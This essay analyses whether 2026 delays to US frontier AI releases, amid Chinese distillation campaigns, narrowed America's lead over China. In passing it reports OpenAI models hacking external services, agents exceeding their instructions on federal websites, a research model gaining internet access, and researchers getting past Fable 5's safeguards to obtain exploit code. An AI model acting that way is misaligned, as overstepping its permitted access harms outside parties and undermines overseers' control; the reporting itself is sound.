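Such complaints go back at least to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In the September report, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, 23 million to Moonshot, and 12 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

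American officials made similar accusations. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo about the practice in April (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In July he alleged that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable 5 to build K3 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). At the end of September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

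The strongest official statement came from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies wrote that distillation was the core of six Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and that it shortened their development times significantly, but they did not estimate by how much. They also mistakenly listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in early 2025, months before either American model existed.

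For K3 in particular, the public evidence is mixed. Soon after Kratsios made his allegation, researchers objected that it lacked evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). *Did Moonshot's Kimi K3 Distill Claude or GPT?*, a blog post by the software company MindStudio, points out that Fable 5 had been widely available for only about 18 days before K3's launch, which left little time to collect answers, train on them and test the result. The three agencies nevertheless maintain that Moonshot extracted significant Fable 5 data for K3. Anthropic said that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, but that the vast majority went to Opus, a less capable line of models than Fable.

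One user found that K3 identified itself as Claude about one time in ten. This suggests that Moonshot trained it on Claude's writing, though Moonshot may have collected that writing by accident, because there is so much of it on the internet. K3 was also much weaker at hacking than at ordinary programming. One explanation that thezvi discusses is that Fable refuses hacking tasks, so Moonshot had no hacking answers to copy. But Moonshot may have left hacking out of the training data, or K3 may be poor at complex reasoning.

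According to Anthropic, Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, tried to distil Fable's hacking skills and gave up when the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. The same kind of substitution limits what a release delay can achieve, because followers can still learn a lot from the previous American model, which stays on sale.

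Even so, followers do seem to depend on models being released. Anthropic reported that every distillation attack it had found since February targeted models on general sale, and that it had seen no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it gives only to selected customers. Anthropic may have missed some, but a model with a few hundred vetted users is harder to distil than one that anyone with a credit card can use. Legal remedies look less promising than limiting access. Lawfare doubts that governments can shut down the grey market of resellers who supply Chinese companies with access, because it is too profitable.

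### From distillation to a value for q

The number of exchanges is weak evidence of how much a student model gained from them. thezvi observes that Moonshot would distil Claude even if it helped only slightly, since distillation costs little compared with training a model. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but Anthropic is an injured party with an interest in stricter rules, and it gave no figures.

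The independent researcher Gavin Leech made one of the few attempts at a breakdown. His guess, which thezvi reproduces, divides up K3's outsized gains on benchmarks:

| Source of the gains | Share |
|---|---|
| Training aimed at benchmarks | 25% |
| Training aimed at common uses, with shallow generalisation | 20% |
| Cheating on tests and gaming of rewards | 20% |
| Distillation from Claude | 15% |
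| Real gains that carry over to unfamiliar tasks | 10% |
| Innovations that Western developers did not already have | 10% |

Of the 15 percent for distillation, Leech assigned three points to copying outputs, five to Moonshot's own training material graded by American models, and seven to using American models as judges. If he is right, most of the benefit comes from using American models to grade and judge, and relatively little from copying their outputs.

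The 0.15 in this table measures something different from q, because Leech was explaining why K3 did so well on tests, not where all its abilities came from. Distillation could account for a larger or smaller share of those abilities. A share of ability is also different from a delay. If distillation gave K3 15 percent of its ability, Moonshot would lose that whole 15 percent during a month without the newest Claude only if the older Claude were useless as a substitute. On the other hand, followers learn from releases even without distilling them. They can see which abilities are possible and which products sell, and can work out from the outputs how the developer achieved those abilities.

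Developers train a model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous body of text. In post-training, the developer teaches it to reason, use tools and follow instructions. Distillation probably helps much more with post-training. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated from K3's performance on a mathematics test that its pre-training was about eight months behind. thezvi thinks its post-training was closer to the frontier, partly because of distillation. Delaying an American release would therefore do little to hold back Moonshot's pre-training, which is the slower and more expensive stage.

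In *America First*, mtslive extends the argument about dependence. If Chinese progress follows American releases, the United States could slow the whole world's progress by slowing its own, without a treaty. American companies might even keep their lead, since they could keep improving their models internally while showing the public less. mtslive calls this speculation and wishes someone would measure how much of each foreign model derives from public American ones. That measurement would provide most of what is needed to estimate q in the formula.

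The idea exposes a tension in the official American position. If distillation is the core of Chinese companies' strategy, as the three agencies wrote, then q is large, and holding back a model for a month should hurt those companies at least as much as it hurts its developer. A government that believes this has less reason to fear delay. The public lead would still shrink as the follower catches up with the last released model, but a company that relies on copying can only approach that model, not pass it. thezvi expects that moving from following to leading would be so difficult and expensive for Chinese developers that it would take a while even if American ones paused completely.

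### What Chinese developers invent for themselves

But Chinese developers also invent methods of their own, and everything they invent lowers q. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) introduced MuonClip, a new version of the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Moonshot used it to train K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any of the sudden jumps in error that sometimes waste days of work in large training runs.

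For K3, Moonshot changed how the model handles long texts. In the standard design, a model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, which takes a great deal of computation when the text is long. Kimi Delta Attention, which K3 uses in most of its layers, instead keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it as the model reads. Before storing a new item, the model removes anything the memory wrongly associates with that item. SemiAnalysis explains that Moonshot also let different parts of the memory fade at different rates, and wrote special chip software to make the method fast.

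Moonshot says such changes, together with better data and training methods, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2. On Alexander's scale, 2.5 times as much effective compute is worth five to ten months. Moonshot took about a year to achieve this, and American developers were improving their own methods in the meantime, so the lead did not shrink by that amount. K3 is also nearly three times the size of K2, with 2.8 trillion parameters against one trillion. thezvi thinks this size, which distillation cannot provide, explains many of K3's gains.

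Leech gave innovation only 10 percent of the credit because he thought Western developers already knew most of K3's techniques or would have found them obvious. One critic replied that a technique that saves chips does add ability, because the developer can use the freed chips for a bigger model. That reply seems right, and it matters more in China, where chips are scarce. Ball, who used K3 for programming, also rejected the idea that distillation explains its performance. He works for one of Moonshot's competitors, which makes his praise more credible.

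A q close to 1 would mean that Moonshot made no progress whenever American companies released nothing, which is very unlikely given its record of invention. A q of zero would mean that several companies were running thousands of fake accounts for no benefit. If p and q are both between zero and 0.3, a one-month delay would permanently lengthen or shorten the lead by less than ten days.

### Stolen weights and secrets

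A country can lose far more of its lead to theft than to any of this. A thief who copies a model's weights gets all its abilities at once, whereas distillation gives only a partial imitation. Theft also doesn't depend on release, because the weights are on the developer's computers from the day training ends, and an early version is there before that. Covino and Delaney argue in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* that unreleased models are the greater risk for this reason, and that companies can't protect them without the government's help.

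Suppose there is a 10 percent chance in a given year that a rival steals the best American model and wipes out a seven-month lead. The expected loss is 0.7 months, seven times the loss from a one-month delay in the top row of the first table. The 10 percent is invented, and the lead might partly recover, because the rival would still need chips to run the model and skill to build the next one. But a single delay of that kind would cause the larger expected loss only if the chance of theft were below about 1.5 percent a year.

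Stealing research secrets doesn't give the thief a finished model, but the benefit can last longer because a good training method improves every later model. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios.

Employees are a weak point for weights as well. ailabwatch, a blog that examines AI companies' safety plans, criticised Anthropic for excluding some insiders from the threats its security standard must withstand. Many outsiders can hack an insider's account, so a company that is vulnerable to its own staff is also vulnerable to them. Anthropic had also promised that a later standard would protect weights against theft by governments, but the blog found no plan that made this promise credible. These criticisms concern written policies, and a company's actual defences may be better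 or worse.

Delaying a release gives a rival government more reason to steal the model, because for that month it can't buy access to the model or distil it. But the rules that come with a delay may improve security. Alexander notes that SB 53, a California safety law, requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased weights, and he considers it the strictest AI security law in force.

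## What happened when releases were delayed in 2026?

Between June and October 2026, the US government kept two American frontier models from the public for less than three weeks each, and OpenAI interrupted its training twice and cancelled one release. This followed Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. After the announcement, President Trump's staff began drafting AI rules, although he had campaigned on repealing his predecessor's.

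### A signing called off

Under the draft executive order, a developer could choose to give the government access to a new model for up to 90 days before release. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, the law scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) called this "a real cost in a fast-moving race", because a company that took part would release its models later than one that didn't. They also doubted that CAISI, the federal testing office, had enough staff to test the models, since developers had recently released six in three months. They still thought the delay was justified, given how much damage the new models could do to computer systems.

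Trump was due to sign the order on May 21. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already in the air. Trump said that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want "to do anything to get in the way of that lead". According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, he had spoken with David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg since the previous evening. Only Sacks's objections became public, through second-hand reports that he had warned voluntary reviews could harden into a licensing system, slow American developers and hand China the lead. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation", so it is unclear whether protecting the lead was his reason or only his justification.

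Trump signed a revised order 12 days later. The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), sets a 30-day limit that ends when trusted partners get the model, whereas the draft's 90 days apparently ran until release. The final order doesn't limit how long partners may have a model before the public does, so a company that used all 30 days and then gave its partners two months would still take about 90 days in total. Both the draft and the final order ruled out compulsory licensing.

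The order gave agencies 60 days to write the detailed procedure. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that, without settled rules, officials would intervene case by case and under pressure. Officials did so twice before the 60 days ended.

### Fable 5, June 12 to July 1

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. On June 12, the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from both models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 after 19 days offline.

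The cause of the suspension was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, attackers could still get from a Chinese model whatever the suspension denied them. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that result, but other researchers could repeat the test.

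Anthropic gave no figure for lost revenue. To satisfy the government, the company trained a stricter filter, which stayed in place after the suspension ended. The filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Unlike an ordinary release delay, it took the best model away from some of the company's own researchers, so it probably slowed research a little. Anthropic didn't say how many people it affected. Even if a third of the researchers had got nothing done for 19 days, which is surely too pessimistic, the company would have lost the equivalent of about six days of research.

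Anthropic worried more about the precedent. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. But it argued that every company's safeguards have weaknesses of this kind, and that applying the same standard to all would "essentially halt all new model deployments". A company can recover from a 19-day suspension, but a standard that nobody can meet would delay releases indefinitely.

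### GPT-5.6, June 26 to July 9

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, after showing it to officials over the previous month. Two days before the planned launch, Sam Altman told staff that the government wanted a short list of partners to have it first and would approve them one by one. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, described this as the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology.

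About 20 companies got GPT-5.6 on June 26. The Commerce Department then approved a wider release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. The public launch began on July 9 (Quartz, 2026), so the delay was 13 days. This excludes the earlier month of previews because OpenAI was still preparing the launch then.

OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend networks, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). That harms customers, and possibly security, rather than research. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) went further, warning on June 30 that the restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and hand Chinese companies a victory in both development and foreign sales. The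 point about sales is stronger, since foreign customers had just seen Washington cut them off from an American model without notice.

### The secret framework

The administration finished its review procedure in early August but did not publish it. On August 4, officials described it to executives from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, they said the procedure exempted open-weight models for now, although they were considering extending it to those models. The tests that decide which models it covers are classified.

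Because of the open-weight exemption, American companies with closed models face a review that most of their Chinese competitors do not. Ending the exemption might not help, because it would subject American open-weight developers to review, while Chinese companies could still publish their models in China.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank and persistent critic of Trump, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the procedure was voluntary in name only, because no company could comfortably refuse a request after the government had forced Fable 5 offline. It mainly feared favouritism, since a president could hold back one company's model and let a competitor's through.

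The secrecy also makes it hard to measure how long the procedure delays releases. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, and outsiders can't easily tell whether either model had waited for approval. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, British testers would have to wait until the American review ended, which could lengthen the total delay.

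### OpenAI interrupts its own work

OpenAI's pauses were its own decision. The first followed a July incident in which its models hacked four unnamed services and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Then, on August 7, OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its own safety rules.

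On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and software rewards it for success. The largest planned run and many other experiments were still on hold. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it didn't say how many weeks it had lost. This is direct testimony from a developer that a safety measure slowed its research, whereas it isn't clear that either of the June delays did.

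The announcement didn't keep Astra from the public for long. OpenAI released the model on September 3, along with its *Safety overview* (2026), and Semafor reported that businesses would get Astra first so they could fix weaknesses in their systems. OpenAI had never announced a launch date, so nobody outside the company knows how late the model was.

The new monitoring may set OpenAI back further than the pause. OpenAI estimated that monitoring an activity adds roughly 20 percent to the computing it needs. On Scott Alexander's rough scale for converting compute into lead, that would set the company back one to two months if it monitored all its computing, or 10 to 20 days if it monitored a third. The setback would last as long as the monitoring continued, but it would not grow with each new model.

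OpenAI announced another pause in late September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites during the summer, apparently without revealing any private information. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dated the pause from September 20 to October 1 and gave a different cause, a research model that had gained limited access to the internet. The pause therefore lasted 11 days and began before the public heard of it.

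Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and was leading China "by a lot". The second remark weakens the first, because a country that far ahead could delay releases briefly and keep its lead.

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that the launch had been due in October and that internal tests had found problems, including with how the model handled the limits of its authority. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Counting the delay as a setback assumes that the shelved model was worth having, but customers may not want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

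| Delay | Dates | Length | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 suspension | June 12 to July 1 | 19 days | All customers' access, and access for Anthropic's foreign staff |
| GPT-5.6 staged release | June 26 to July 9 | 13 days | Public access, except for about 20 companies |
| OpenAI's first pause | Disclosed August 18 | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Reinforcement learning on the latest models |
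| OpenAI's second pause | September 20 to October 1 | 11 days | Training and evaluation of the most capable models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Due in October | Until its successor in November | One release |

The time the country lost isn't simply the sum of these delays. The two June delays overlapped, so the government held back at least one leading model for 27 days, not 32. OpenAI's pauses slowed OpenAI, but the national lead depends on whichever American company is ahead. Anthropic said in August that its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and it kept working.

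### Did the delays shorten the lead?

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, a week after GPT-5.6 reached the public and 15 days after Fable 5 came back. To people who already believed that delay helps China, this timing would have looked like strong support.

The figures partly support that view. On the Intelligence Index, which favours everyday usefulness, the blogger scaling01 put K3 as little as 1.2 months behind the American models. That matches the 37 days between Fable 5's release on June 9 and K3's announcement. But because of the government's suspension, customers could use Fable 5 on only about 18 of those days, which halved the time Anthropic had to sell it before a Chinese near-equal appeared. GPT-5.6 was on general sale for a week before K3 arrived, instead of the 20 days OpenAI had planned on. Moonshot didn't have to work any faster to benefit from these delays, and it may have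 timed its launch to exploit American customers' frustration.

The evidence suggests that the delays did not also help Chinese developers build better models. On Epoch AI's index, which gives more weight to hard reasoning, K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, so the American models it had caught up with came out in February and early March, before Washington had delayed any releases. Moving the June release dates would not change that gap. K3's early training data and its fit with the earlier Chinese trend support the same conclusion.

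Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the American lead shrank by six percentage points between early 2026 and May, before the first delay, and by about another six by September, after the delays. This suggests that the delays did not change the trend. Someone who blames the delays could reply that the first fall removed two-fifths of the lead at the time, while the second removed two-thirds. These estimates are too crude to settle the matter.

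Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind by Sebastian Raschka's method when its weights came out on November 4. If OpenAI's two-week pause delayed GPT-6 Astra by the full two weeks, and Astra would also have matched Kimi's score on the index Raschka used, then without the pause Astra would have come out on August 20 and the gap would have been 76 days. The pause would therefore have taken 12 days off the measured lead, a noticeable amount but far too little to explain how close Moonshot had come.

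These comparisons can rule out a large and immediate effect on what Chinese models could do, but not a slow one. A frontier model takes many months to plan and train, so if the June restrictions led Chinese companies to raise more money or hire more researchers, the results would mostly appear in 2027. The effects of any harm to American developers' investment would also mostly appear then.

There were also only five delays, at two companies, in about four months. Officials and executives held back several of the models because those models had become much better at hacking. That improvement lengthens the American lead at the same time as the delay shortens it, so a simple before-and-after comparison could miss a loss caused by the delay.

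The public scores also leave out unreleased models on both sides. Above all, nobody can observe what would have happened in 2026 if Fable 5 had stayed on sale and OpenAI had trained without interruption.

On the evidence up to December, the delays shortened American companies' head start with customers by several weeks, while the narrowing gap in ability looks like a continuation of the earlier trend. Chinese models that began training after June will provide a better test. If the delays helped Chinese developers, those models should score above the earlier Chinese trend on Epoch's index, and by more than American models have risen above the earlier American trend.

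## Could a country that falls behind never catch up?

Even a small loss would matter if the country could never win it back. Marc Thiessen, a columnist, and Chris Brose, the president of the defence technology company Anduril, argued in the *Washington Post* in September 2026 that this could happen in AI. They reasoned that a country with fewer missiles than its rival can build more, but that the best AI systems help to build better ones, so the country in front may pull away for good. *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, applies the same idea to delay. It says that each American delay "catapults the adversary further forward" and that America would not regain its dominance in our lifetimes.

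Taken literally, the claim that followers never catch up implies that China can never overtake the United States, however long the United States delays. The argument therefore works only if there is a turning point after which a follower can no longer catch up. A one-month delay would then give China a permanent lead only if the United States would otherwise have reached that point less than a month before China. A defender can answer that nobody knows when the turning point will come or how large the lead is, and that a wider lead at that point may be very valuable.

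### AI that builds AI

The mechanism behind the claim is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the full form as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with no human help. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that stage and that reaching it was not inevitable. But its engineers were already shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025.

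Producing eight times as much code can speed up research by much less than eight times. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the week writing code, and AI makes the coding eight times faster but nothing else. The week's work now takes about 56 percent of a week, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast. Some of the extra code may also be code nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

### A seven-month lead at different speeds

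Suppose two countries follow the same path of progress, seven months apart, and capability doubles at a steady rate. The leader is then 2^(lead ÷ doubling time) times as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every seven months, the leader is twice as capable. If it doubles every month, the leader is 2^7, or 128, times as capable, and losing one month of the lead cuts that to 64.

A real rate comes from the length of the tasks that AI agents complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for them. According to Globaia, the testing nonprofit METR found that this length has doubled every 129 days since 2023. The third row of the table shows what would happen if it doubled twice as often.

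| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage, seven months ahead | Leader's advantage, six months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 129 days | 3.1 times | 2.7 times |
| 65 days | 9.9 times | 7.1 times |
| 1 month | 128 times | 64 times |

Thiessen and Brose are right about one thing here. The faster AI improves, the more a month is worth.

However, "128 times as capable" sounds more precise than it is, because two measures of the same models grow differently. Task length doubles every few months, while the best score on Epoch AI's index rises in a straight line. At the rates of recent years, each doubling of task length corresponds to about five points on the index. Seven doublings, or a factor of 128, would be about 35 points, roughly the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. That is an enormous advantage, but whether it would let one country dominate another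 depends on what the models can do, which can't be judged from the multiple alone.

In every row, the rival still reaches the leader's present level seven months later. This holds for any pattern of growth, however explosive, as long as each country's speed depends only on how good its own models are, because both countries then follow the same curve seven months apart. Self-improvement can make a seven-month lead matter far more, but it can't by itself make the lead longer.

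### What could make a lead permanent

A lead would grow if the leader got feedback that its rival never did. A secret research method might have that effect, or a highly capable model that a company kept for its own staff. At present, much of the benefit reaches rivals through distillation, even from the military. Elbaum (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that the Pentagon's systems rely on public models. Anyone who wants a permanent lead therefore has a reason to hold models back, the opposite of what the argument against delay recommends.

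A leader with more compute could also widen the gap. If a shortage of chips made the rival take twice as long over every step, work that takes the leader 12 months would take the rival 24, and a seven-month lead would grow to 19 months. The leader would then regain a month lost to a delay after one more month of work. The United States has roughly nine times China's total computing power, so for now this route to a permanent lead favours the Americans. It would work against them if China ever had more chips.

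Finally, the leader could use its advantage to stop the follower, for example by sabotaging its data centres or threatening the companies that supply them. The follower can foresee this and may act first. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. Bauschard writes that a very large lead could look to China like "a closing window". A country that hurries towards a permanent lead may therefore provoke an attack that it would have avoided with a smaller one.

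All three causes depend on what happens inside AI companies and between governments, and a pre-release review that lets research continue affects none of them. The claim that a country that falls behind could never catch up is therefore a much better argument against pausing research than against delaying releases.

### Is AI research speeding up?

In August 2026 the two most useful trend lines differed on whether AI development was speeding up. Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had greatly sped up the company's research, but had not doubled its pace. On Epoch AI's index, which covers every major developer, the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, with no sign of a recent change in that rate.

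In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration on three of the four measures it examined. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People invented those models, so the finding is no evidence that AI had begun to improve itself. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, similarly concluded earlier in the year that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

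The choice of dates explains part of the August disagreement. The best score in Epoch's list rose at 13 points a year between September 2024 and October 2025, then at 18 points a year, or 1.4 times as fast, until Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026. No model released by August 2 beat Fable 5, so extending the second period to that date lowers its rate to 15. Given the error in Fable 5's score, the rate through June 9 could be anywhere from about 13 to 23.

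Anthropic also uses its own version of the index, which combines internal and public tests, according to the method notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. More importantly, this version can include models Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. That reading no longer fits once the internal models are added.

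The best evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November by METR, an outside group. Anthropic let METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spend 11 weeks at the company. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing and staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to AP (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

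The full finding is less tidy. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details:

- METR's overall judgement is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times.
- On Anthropic's index alone, the figure is 1.9 times, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
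- With models from all developers included, the figure falls to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.
- METR guesses that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the present acceleration.

The 1.4 figure is probably more relevant to a contest between countries, because the national lead depends on the best American model from any company. That figure also matches the rise in Epoch's public scores up to June.

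Readers can't check most of the case for a higher number. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That is a fair reason in a race, but it means the public has to rely on METR's word. METR does not seem to have sought a dramatic result. Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected much acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

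METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August report, which Brinsa (2026) compares with the public version in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that a figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

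### Will the acceleration feed on itself?

A single doubling of speed would not produce a runaway lead, which would require each gain to cause the next. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what the doubling implies. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

A model's capability depends on the computing used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If computing grows at its usual rate, the methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain requires four to nine times as much labour. Sustaining the new pace takes even more, because the easy discoveries are made first. Cotra estimates about ten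 times as much labour, with great uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

Better models do more research, but each further discovery takes more research to make. If the first effect is stronger, progress keeps accelerating, and in Cotra's simplest extrapolation it reaches superintelligence within a year. If the second is stronger, progress slows back down. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

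Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects bottlenecks to outweigh the speedup from AI. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they ship only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. Individual scientists have likewise become more productive, while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. Narayanan predicts that AI will take over every task people can specify, but that the essential, hard-to-define work between those tasks will keep humans in the process and limit its speed.

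METR's result addresses part of this objection, since the index measures how good the finished models are rather than how much code the staff wrote. But the index covers well-specified tasks, and Narayanan's bottleneck lies in tasks that are not well specified. One year of data from one company can't show which view is right about the following year.

### Have followers fallen further behind?

If leaders were already pulling away, Chinese developers should be taking longer and longer to match American models. The table uses Epoch AI's scores to test this. It lists each new Chinese record between January and July 2026 and the first American model that scored at least as high.

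| Chinese model | Released | First American model to match it | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | January 27 | GPT-5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | March 31 | GPT-5 | 7.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 7 | Gemini 3 Pro | 4.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 20 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 19 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 16 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 |

Chinese companies kept pace with the public American frontier during the months when METR thinks Anthropic was speeding up. Their lag appears to have narrowed, but the scores could be off by two or three points either way, so the narrowing may not be real.

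Rankings have also changed among American companies. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it was 3.6 months behind OpenAI on this index. Less than seven months later, Anthropic held the record with Fable 5, though by less than a point. This example slightly overstates how easily a country that is behind could catch up, because American companies can buy the same chips and hire each other's researchers, which Moonshot can't easily do.

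None of this rules out a future turning point, and its first signs would appear in unreleased models. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, later extrapolated from Anthropic's internal figures that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. Chinese developers could reach the same stage some months later, unless a chip shortage delays them.

### From better models to national power

Suppose one country did hold a large and lasting lead in models. The cybersecurity expert Dmitri Alperovitch predicts that whoever runs the best models on the best infrastructure will probably win the 21st century, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. Dario Amodei fears that a leading China could use AI-driven drones, for instance, to dominate democracies militarily.

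Bauschard calls this an incomplete chain. To turn a better model into a better drone force, a country needs minerals, components, electricity, factories, engineers and trained units, and it must get the drones to where the fighting is. A country may also lead in several of these and trail in others. Bauschard would ask whether any advantage works outside a benchmark, defeats the other side's countermeasures, and lasts beyond the next release. A higher place on a leaderboard would not pass those tests, but a model that could break into American weapons systems undetected would.

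Brose has made part of this case himself. In an April 2026 Hoover Institution interview, he argued that the United States was dangerously unprepared for a long war because it had limited industrial capacity and few munitions in stock. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* goes further and calls a lead of three to seven months "effectively meaningless" militarily, because armed forces take years to adopt new technology. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* suggests that China may be years ahead in using AI in factories, ports and power grids.

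A leader can lose its lead if its production is slow. If the leader's AI designs a new weapon today, its factories might need 24 months to produce it in quantity. The rival's AI might produce an equal design seven months later, but its factories might need only 12 months. The rival would then have the weapon in month 19, five months before the leader.

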